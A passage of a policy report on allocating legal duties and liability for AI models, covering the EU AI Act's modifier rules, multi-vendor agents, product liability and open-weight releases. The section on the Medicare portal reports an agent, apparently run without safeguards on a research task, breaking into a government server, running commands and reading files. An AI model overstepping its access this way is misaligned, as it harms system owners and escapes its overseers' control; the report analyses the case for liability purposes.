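A model can also reach Europe through a customer outside Europe. Suppose the Californian developer licenses its model to a firm in Toronto, which builds a contract-drafting tool and sells it in Lisbon. Under the European Commission's guidelines, placing the tool on the EU market also places the model there, and the developer is the model's provider even if it has never had a European customer.

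The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for the EU market. If the Toronto firm sells its tool in Lisbon anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. The firm would have to document a training run it took no part in, summarise data it has never seen, and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate and secure it.

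A firm in that position could hardly comply, so in practice the rule keeps the tool out of Europe. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to meet the Act's requirements, and without such a rule a developer could supply European users through intermediaries without anybody being responsible for the model. The rule makes sense as a deterrent, but it puts the duty on a firm that has neither the information nor the means to carry it out.

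### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a client article by the law firm Orrick, finds that it is not always clear whether the burden falls on the original provider, the modifier or both. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold, mentioned earlier, is a third of the original model's training compute.

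Llama 3.1 405B shows how high that is. A third of its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25. By the usual rule of thumb, a modifier would reach that after:

(1.27 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5.2 × 10^12 tokens

A third of the tokens Meta used to train the model is 5.2 trillion. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a lot of text for most businesses, uses 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.006% of the original compute.

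The Commission bases the general idea of the rule on its guide to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that authorities and product makers need to know about it, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also thinks its developer could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect that risk. This implies that the developer is expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes.

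A modifier that does become a provider usually has fairly light duties, because its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties.

If the modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the guidelines use a legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other. The modifier then has to use less than a third of that amount.

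| Original model | Threshold if its compute is known | Threshold if it is unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times lower |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 times lower |
| A frontier model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 times lower |

Two firms could each use 10^25 FLOP to make the same change to the frontier model and have different duties. A firm that knew how much compute was used to train the original model would have no duties as a model provider, while a firm that didn't know would have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

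The fallback has some logic as a precaution. A model that is in the top tier because of its compute used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of 10^25 is about the lowest the true threshold could be. But the fallback puts the modifier at a disadvantage whenever the original developer chooses not to disclose the model's compute. The Commission's FAQ lists computing resources in the file for the authorities, but not in the file for product makers. Adding the compute figure to the product makers' file, or letting modifiers ask the AI Office which threshold applies to them, would remove most of the problem. Raising the 10^25 figure would also bring the fallback closer to the true threshold for frontier models, since the fallback is always a third of that figure.

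### Whether compute measures a significant change

Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. If an outside firm had done the reinforcement learning in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, it would have used only about 7% of the original compute, as counted under the one-third rule. For a model without systemic risk, that count excludes the compute used to generate the attempts. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take far less compute than that reinforcement learning.

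The rule can also catch harmless changes. A university consortium that trained Llama 3.1 405B on six trillion tokens of text in smaller European languages would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though the training would improve the model's Estonian and Maltese without making it more useful for planning a cyberattack.

Several small modifications can add up to a large one. Suppose three firms modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute that went into the version it received. The total compute used is then 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the original amount. None of the three firms has crossed the threshold, so each can treat the original developer as the model's provider, even though the final model is very different from the one the developer released.

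Merging is even harder to classify. Hobbyists often average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same model, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer. Under the guidelines, the merged model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the weights that went into it, but they do not specify whether to count the shared original twice. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model would exceed 10^25 FLOP and fall in the systemic-risk tier only if the original were counted twice.

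The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. But its guidelines describe no exceptions to this figure, although they describe exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 test. The Commission also tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. A firm that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to object if the Commission later treated it as a provider.

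The European Commission's more recent guidance has not changed the figure. Its general FAQ on the AI Act repeats the one-third rule and the fallback, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future because few modifications currently meet it. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, makes the test sound broader, describing an FAQ in which obligations can shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. The general FAQ leaves more room for judgement about whose authority a model was trained under, which can depend on contracts among other things.

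That question matters for customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's own service. The customer chooses the examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If the developer made it, the change is part of the developer's own model, and the developer might have to keep its documentation up to date for thousands of customers' versions. If the customer made it, the one-third rule applies and in practice nobody has to document it. Treating the developer as the modifier puts the duty on the firm with the technical means to fulfill it, though it may have promised its customers not to look at their data.

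### Whether to regulate downstream developers

The argument for giving downstream modifiers more duties is that they can undo what the law requires of the original developer. A model may pass every test before release, then become more capable or lose its safeguards after someone modifies it a week later. The developer may never learn of the change, but the modifier knows what it did and is often the only one who could have tested the result.

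There are practical objections to regulating downstream modifiers, who are numerous and varied, many of them individuals or very small firms. A regulator could inspect only a few. Modifiers depend on the original developer for information and sometimes for access to the model, so they might be unable to meet a duty to assess its risks. Large developers, which can modify their own models in-house and already employ compliance staff, would gain an advantage over them. Some people would ignore the rules, including those most likely to use a model for crime.

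Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for anticipating modifications. The developer could test how easily fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability, screen the data that customers upload, and refuse some customers. Regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise. This approach works reasonably well while the developer keeps the weights private, but much less well after it publishes them. It also gives developers a reason to restrict harmless customers.

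The objections to regulating modifiers apply mainly to demanding duties, such as evaluating a model for biological risks, and much less to a duty to document one's changes. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the Act's duties for model providers manageable, and the duties for modifiers are narrower. The Munich firm could describe its CVs, its fine-tuning method and its test results in a few pages.

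The Act would probably work better with two thresholds for modifiers. Under the lower one, commercial modifiers that supply their version to others would have to pass on a short record of the change. The higher one would trigger the extra safety duties if the modification was likely to raise a serious risk, for example because it added training in virology or removed refusals, with compute as a supporting indicator. The Commission might worry that even a short record would discourage small firms. Nobody seems to know how many modifiers the lower threshold would cover or how many hours the record would take, so evidence on both would help.

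### Giving duties to whoever can best act

These proposals rest on the more general principle that a duty should go to whoever is best placed to carry it out. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each firm's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The business that uses the AI in a regulated activity would still have the main responsibility, but the law would also recognise what developers and integrators contributed. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to repeat sensitive training data, a problem its developer can deal with more reliably than a thousand product makers each adding a filter.

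Responsibility is hard to assign because contribution, knowledge, control and capacity often lie with different organisations. In the hiring chain, the Munich firm may have contributed most to the unfair score, while the Californian developer has the strongest technical staff. The start-up controls how the tool turns a CV into a score. The hospital could have prevented the harm most easily, by having someone read the low-scoring applications.

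If a developer's duties depend on what it knows, it also has a reason to avoid finding out. A developer that never tests for discrimination could argue that it knew of none to disclose. The law can reduce this problem by basing the duty on what a firm could reasonably have found out, but someone then has to decide which tests were reasonable.

Companies also need to know their duties in advance. A court looking back at one accident can sensibly ask who was best able to act, but that question is frightening for a ten-person firm deciding whether to release a product. The one-third rule is crude, but a firm that knows the original compute can check it with a simple calculation. Asking who is best able to act is therefore more useful to legislators deciding how to divide duties than as a rule for companies to apply themselves. It suggests that the division should depend on things a firm already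 knows, such as what data it added and what uses it sells the product for.

### An agent built from several firms' parts

Responsibility for agents is hard to allocate because many firms can contribute to one agent. The European Commission says the Act's definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents, but it describes its thinking on them as preliminary. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the existing roles are enough, because those roles are based on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

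A hypothetical firm in Antwerp builds an agent to process housing-benefit applications for a city council. An American developer's model plans the work and makes the decisions. A program from Milan reads payslips, and a framework from Berlin passes information between the parts and keeps a shortened record of each case. A free open-source connector links the agent to the council's database.

One applicant earns €1,500 a month and qualifies for help. She uploads a payslip showing €4,500 for three months. The Milan program reads the amount correctly but flags the pay period as uncertain. The Berlin framework drops the flag when it shortens the record. The model then compares €4,500 with the monthly income limit of €2,000 and rejects the application, even though every part has worked as its maker described.

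Deciding who gets public benefits is a high-risk use, so the Antwerp firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must manage the risks of the whole agent. The council is the deployer. The firm's suppliers in Milan and Berlin and the model's developer must agree in writing what information they will give the firm. The volunteers who wrote the connector are exempt from this requirement.

More disclosure would probably not have prevented the mistake. The Milan firm's manual may well explain the flag, and the Berlin firm's may explain how its framework shortens records, but to catch the mistake someone would have had to read both with a three-month payslip in mind. Reed and colleagues describe this kind of risk as arising from the interaction between parts, and no single supplier had much reason to look for it.

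The council and every firm except the connector's developers could have done something. If the law had only told each to do what it could do best, each might have assumed that another had tested how the agent handles unusual payslips. The Act helps by making one firm, the Antwerp firm, responsible for the whole agent. It chose the parts, knows what the agent is for, and could have run a few hundred varied payslips through it before the council's first applicant arrived. The suppliers' duty to share information supports a test that the Antwerp firm has to run anyway.

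The division of duties becomes less reliable if the agent can choose its own tools and suppliers. Reed and colleagues note that agents can recruit other AI systems and call on outside tools. Suppose the Milan program is offline, and the agent finds another payslip reader online and pays a few cents to use it. The Antwerp firm has no written agreement with that service and may not learn about it until later. The Act requires an agreement with suppliers whose services are used in a high-risk system, so the firm would seem to be in breach as soon as the agent sent the payslip.

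Outside the high-risk uses, the Act does not require an agent's makers to reach agreements with the owners of the services it uses. The Tallinn firm's coding agent could pass part of a job to a service that its makers had never examined, and neither they nor the service's owner would have to test how the agent and the service behave together. The firm can avoid this by limiting the agent to an approved list of services. The agent would then sometimes have to stop and wait, but that is better than sending someone's payslip to a stranger.

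## Who pays when a model causes harm

If the Antwerp firm never tested its benefits agent on unusual payslips, it may have broken the AI Act, and a regulator could fine it, but the applicant would receive none of the money. The Act sets rules that firms must follow before anyone is hurt, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The applicant would have to seek that in court, under liability law, from whoever is responsible.

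Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents if they expect to pay for them. Under this approach, legislators do not have to list the precautions in advance, which is attractive when nobody knows how people will use a model next year.

Under negligence, people pay for harm they caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. EU product liability is strict in that the victim must show a defect but need not show carelessness.

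### What a victim has to prove

A negligence claim usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The maker of a CV-scoring tool can check its scores against past hiring decisions, but a foundation model has no single task to test it on. Wang and colleagues point out that the tasks in general benchmarks often differ from what people use the models for. A developer can therefore say that it ran all the usual tests and that none resembled the case in court.

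Agents make harm even harder to foresee, because the user sets the goal but the agent works out the means. Reed and colleagues note that the law holds people responsible for the failures of a machine or human agent they use only when they could have foreseen the risk and guarded against it. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the general type of error was foreseeable. Anyone could have predicted that the Antwerp agent would misread some documents, though not that it would misread a three-month payslip.

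Victims may also struggle to prove that the model caused their injury. The same model may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and its explanation of an answer may be plausible but false. Statistics may not help an individual victim either. Suppose 4 in 100,000 users of a health chatbot would suffer some injury anyway, and a flaw raises the figure to 6. The flaw caused two of every six injuries, so each injured user has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it. Under a "more likely than not" standard, all six would lose, and the developer would pay nothing even though the flaw raised injuries by half.

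### Europe's revised product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and addresses some of these difficulties. It originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. A chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

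Suppose an app made in Porto gives medical advice using a Californian developer's model. It tells a man with chest pains to rest, and he has a heart attack that leaves him disabled.

The app is a product, because the directive covers software whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The directive names AI systems but not models, and it excludes "information" and "the mere source code of software". The Californian developer might argue that a file of weights is only information. That argument will probably fail when the weights are running inside an app and determine what it does, because the directive defines a component to include any intangible item built into a product or connected to it.

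If the model is a defective component and made the app defective, the man can sue either company for the whole amount, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the app's design, for example because the Porto firm had instructed the model not to send people to hospital unnecessarily. Many disputes between model developers and product makers will probably depend on this defence. A product maker can also agree not to claim the money back from a small software supplier, but no contract can reduce what either of them owes the victim.

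A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or worsens a hazard. This test fits the problem better than the one-third rule in the AI Act guidelines, because it depends on danger instead of compute. A firm that used little compute to remove a model's refusals and then sold the result could be a manufacturer in a compensation claim without being a model provider under the AI Act.

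The modifier is not liable if it can show that the damage relates to a part of the product it did not change. This rule works for a bicycle with a new motor and old brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, where fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on another.

### Proof and defences under the directive

The man has to show that his claim is plausible, and the court can then order the companies to hand over relevant evidence. If they refuse, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes this if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, so victims could use a breach of the AI Act to support their claims. But the Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now claimants will have to rely on other safety law.

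The most important presumption for AI applies when proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, even after the disclosure. The man then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his heart attack, and the companies can try to prove otherwise. He does not have to explain how the model works. The six users of the health chatbot might still lose, because a one-in-three chance may not count as "likely".

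The claimant also has to persuade the court that the app was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and nobody has settled what that means for software that gives some wrong answers however well its makers build it. A warning that the app makes mistakes is not enough to make it safe, but a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A court may also find a product defective because another product from the same production series was defective. Every user of a model version has the same weights, so one successful claim could help many others, although the companies would argue that the fault lay in one conversation.

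Manufacturers are usually not liable for defects that appear after a sale, unless the cause is software still under their control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can update it at any time can therefore rarely use this defence. It may instead argue that the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is true of much of models' behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile that argument with the directive's preamble, which would keep manufacturers liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

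Who pays will also depend on the country. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from about August, Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for almost everything. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make the presumptions easier to trigger, but it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

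The same survey found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag later scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

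Delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If Portugal transposes the directive late, the man in Porto will have to use existing Portuguese law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law permits. In Germany he could rely on the new presumptions from the first day.

### Harms that Europe left out

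The directive pays only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A user dies, or develops a medically recognised depression, because of a defective chatbot | Yes |
| A defective agent permanently deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| A defective agent corrupts a hospital's patient files | No, because the hospital uses the data professionally |
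| A biased score costs a nurse a job interview | No, because discrimination alone is not enough |
| A misread payslip costs a tenant her housing benefit | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those for discrimination and financial loss where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

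The nurse in Madrid must therefore rely on older laws. She may have a reasonable claim against the hospital, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest sex discrimination, and women's CVs more often show gaps for raising children. Suing the Californian developer or the Munich firm, neither of which considered her for a job, would be much harder. The benefits applicant can challenge the council's decision, but that would not necessarily make any of the agent's suppliers pay.

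The withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive did not remove any right that victims already had. The proposal would still have required them to prove fault, and it presumed causation only under certain conditions. The withdrawal matters most to people who suffer no physical injury and have no obvious defendant, such as an employer or council. Their chances of compensation now depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

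### Chatbot deaths in American courts

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which traditionally applied it to physical goods and not to ideas or services. Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users have forced judges to consider whether a chatbot is more like a physical good, an idea, or a service.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component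 supplier to proceed, which matters to any company whose model runs inside someone else's product.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, which ended the case before a jury heard it or an appeals court reviewed the ruling. That ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. But if a model learned in training to agree with whatever its user said, its agreement with a suicidal teenager would be both a design flaw and the content of a conversation.

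The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides. Causation is especially hard to prove in such cases because American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death. The families have to show that the chatbot's design contributed to the suicide.

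Warnings can count for more in American cases than under the European directive. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and found no evidence that the company had been negligent. Defamation has its own rules, so the decision is of little help in predicting how courts would treat physical injuries.

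Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish enough information about them. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

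Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety requirements, for at least $1,000 per violation. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further, making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, if a human would have been liable for the same conduct.

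### The argument for making developers strictly liable

The argument for holding developers liable without fault is that they can usually prevent harm from a model at the lowest cost, that liability gives them the right incentive to do so, and that victims get paid.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This supports holding developers liable for dangers built into a model, which they can usually fix more cheaply than the firms that build on it. The argument for developer liability is weaker in the payslip case, because the Antwerp firm was better placed than the model's developer to catch the mistake.

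The second premise is the most persuasive. Under negligence law, a judge has to decide which precautions were reasonable. In a field this new, a developer may win just by doing what its competitors do. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows more than the judge. Suppose an extra test costs €2 million and cuts the chance of a €500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of €500 million, or €5 million. A developer that would have to pay for the accident will run the test, even if no court would have thought to require it.

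Strict liability can also discourage useful work, because a developer does not receive all the benefits of its model. If a free medical chatbot saves 50 lives and causes five deaths, its developer might have to compensate the five families while the 50 survivors pay it nothing. The developer might then withdraw a service that does far more good than harm. The EU directive reduces this problem by requiring a defect, so a chatbot that is as safe as people are entitled to expect creates no liability for the occasional death. But this requirement also brings back some of the uncertainty that strict liability was meant to remove.

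The third premise depends on more than the liability rule. A victim gets paid only if she knows what harmed her, the law recognises her loss, and the developer has the money.

### Users, insurance and empty pockets

One objection to making developers pay is that users control how a model is used. A developer cannot stop a hospital from relying on an applicant's score without reading the CV, and making the developer pay gives the hospital less reason to be careful. The directive allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, but not when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product, its maker still owes the victim the full amount. That seems fair when the flaw made the crime possible. Making a developer pay for every crime in which someone used its model would be harsher, since it would include fraud that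 the criminal could have committed with a search engine. Requiring the victim to show a defect sensibly separates the two cases.

Another objection is that insurers may refuse to cover the risk. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim each year. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the hospitals' accidents are independent, it will rarely pay more than €20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, it might pay nothing for 99 years and €1 billion in the hundredth. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital, and it has no long record of past losses to help it set a price. Some American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

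The directive makes this somewhat harder for insurers, because it forbids countries to cap what a manufacturer owes. Germany's previous law limited payments for deaths and injuries from the same defect to €85 million. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German upper house's opinion on the bill, noted that the bill would raise costs for manufacturers, particularly component makers. Insurers can still limit what their policies pay, but the manufacturer then has to cover the rest. The directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, and that report should show whether the objection is correct.

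The worst accidents could also cost more than a developer owns. If the firm in the testing example has only €100 million, that is the most it can lose. The test then saves the firm only 1% of €100 million, or €1 million. Since the test costs €2 million, the firm skips it, even though it would save society as a whole €5 million. Even the largest developers would be in this position if their model helped someone start a pandemic.

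Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to run the test. Without the test, full cover would cost the firm at least €10 million a year, because a 2% chance of a €500 million loss averages €10 million. With the test, it would cost about €5 million, if the insurer could check that the firm had run it. International agreements on nuclear power combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, but they let countries cap total liability, so the public bears the largest losses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested awarding punitive damages after smaller AI accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. This would make a developer pay for the disaster it risked while it still has the money, but a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to becoming a disaster.

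Where no firm or insurer could pay for a harm, liability cannot replace rules that apply before it occurs. Compensation cannot help people who have died, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of owing more gives it no further reason to be careful.

Strict liability would be especially hard on developers who publish their weights. They cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, monitor how they use it or charge them enough to pay for insurance. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and a firm that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects instead. A university that shares a model for research is therefore probably exempt, but a company that publishes one to attract cloud customers may not be, because giving something away can still be a commercial activity.

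Because of the exclusion, if someone downloads a model directly from a volunteer, with no firm in between, and is injured by following its advice at home, they have nobody to sue under the directive. This is a real drawback, but holding volunteers liable would rarely get victims much money and would stop many people from sharing their work.

### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had been using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from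 another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server, where it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Hollingworth reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

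OpenAI developed the agent, ran it and chose its task, so the usual objection about users does not apply here. It could easily have restricted the agent's internet access. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in its portal, but OpenAI sent an unsupervised agent to look for data. If strict liability for developers is ever justified, it is justified in a case like this.

A negligence claim would also have some chance of succeeding. OpenAI could argue that it asked for research, not a break-in, but an agent with internet access, few safeguards and an instruction to find data might foreseeably try to get past a barrier, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Recovering damages would be harder, because Services Australia's main known losses are the staff hours spent investigating and repairing the portal, and common-law courts restrict negligence claims for financial loss without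 injury or property damage.

A law like the EU directive would not help Services Australia, because it compensates individuals rather than government agencies and does not cover data used for professional purposes. OpenAI could also argue that it had never placed this agent on the market. Patients would have faced the same difficulty if the agent had deleted their files, although a patient whose treatment went wrong as a result would have suffered a kind of harm that the directive recognises.

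Strict liability would remove the need to argue about care, but the damages would still be small. If the investigation and repairs cost A$2 million, that would be a negligible expense for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The agent might have caused far more harm in a different system, but ordinary damages depend only on the harm that occurred. Weil's proposal would make the most difference here.

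The Australian government also learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it, 83 days later. A company that expects to pay for every breach it discloses has a reason not to look for breaches, or not to report the ones it finds. If victims discover only one breach in four, the company pays on average a quarter of the damages it should, and courts would have to quadruple the damages in the discovered case to make up the difference. Requiring companies to report breaches within days, and penalizing those that don't, addresses the problem more directly. The breach strengthened the case for the AI safety law that the Australian government hopes to introduce in 2027.

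## Whether open-weight models should carry different duties

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI could search its agents' past runs and restrict later ones because the model ran on computers it controlled. If someone had downloaded the model and given it the same task, OpenAI would have had no records to search and no way to stop the agent. The developer of an open-weight model is in that position because anyone can download the trained parameters, whatever the licence says.

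Some people think developers who publish weights should have heavier duties. Others would give them lighter ones, because publication lets researchers, small firms and poorer countries use technology that a few companies would otherwise keep to themselves. EU law gives developers of some open models lighter duties, but not if the models pose systemic risk.

### From an interface to a full release

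Developers can share a model in several ways short of publishing everything:

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | Send requests and read the answers | Monitor use, filter answers, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Adapt the model without seeing its weights | All of the above, and screen the training examples |
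| Weights for approved users | Run and change the model under a contract | Choose the recipients, and sue any who break the contract |
| Open weights with a restrictive licence | Run and change the model, with some uses forbidden | Sue violators it can identify |
| Open-source release in the EU sense | Use, change and share the model freely | Publish warnings and better versions |
| Full release with training data and code | Also study and repeat the training | Publish warnings and better versions |

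A developer can move a model down this table at any time, but it cannot reverse a public release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. They wrote the framework, published in November, for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Z.AI publishes the weights of its leading models, so it has an interest in rules that allow this.

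The term "open-source" usually means more than "downloadable", though people often use it for any downloadable model. For a model to qualify, the AI Act requires the provider to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also expects the training code and detailed information about the training data. A model can therefore be open-source under EU law even if outsiders know little about its training data.

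### What the EU exemption covers

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing information for firms that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the Union. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold, would not qualify whatever its licence.

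The Act's reasoning is that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the documents would. The copyright duties remain because engineers cannot tell from the weights which books or websites the developer copied. California and New York do not exempt open models, although their 10^26 FLOP threshold excludes smaller ones.

Whether a provider gets the exemption depends on its licence and on how it makes money. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Only a handful of companies are that large. But under the European Commission's guidelines, any limit based on the number of users disqualifies a licence, so the model is open-weight but not open-source. This seems harsh for a cap that would never affect the Lyon start-up. The alternative is for the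 Commission to decide how high a cap must be to be acceptable, but a provider could then set one that met this threshold and still excluded its main competitors.

Whether advertising income ends the exemption is harder to judge. Suppose a developer in Prague uploads a model to a public repository under an open licence and runs a free chat site that earns money from adverts. Under the Act's preamble, a provider does not qualify for the exemption if it sells its model or makes money from it in other ways, including through related services on a software platform. Putting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it. The Prague developer probably keeps the exemption, because anyone can take the weights without visiting the chat site. It would probably lose the exemption if the chat site were the only way to get the model, or if people had to hand over personal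 data for advertising before downloading it.

A research-only licence fails the test because it forbids commercial use. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a company that lets people use its model only for research has more paperwork than one that lets them do almost anything. A university might still escape the duties by arguing that it shared the model outside any commercial activity and so never placed it on the market. The exemption makes sense as a reward for giving other people rights, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is, because a criminal will ignore a research-only licence as readily as any other.

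### The argument for stricter duties

The argument for stricter duties on open-weight models has four premises: developers cannot take back published weights, people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, developers can no longer monitor use or respond to incidents, and open-weight models are now capable enough for these problems to matter.

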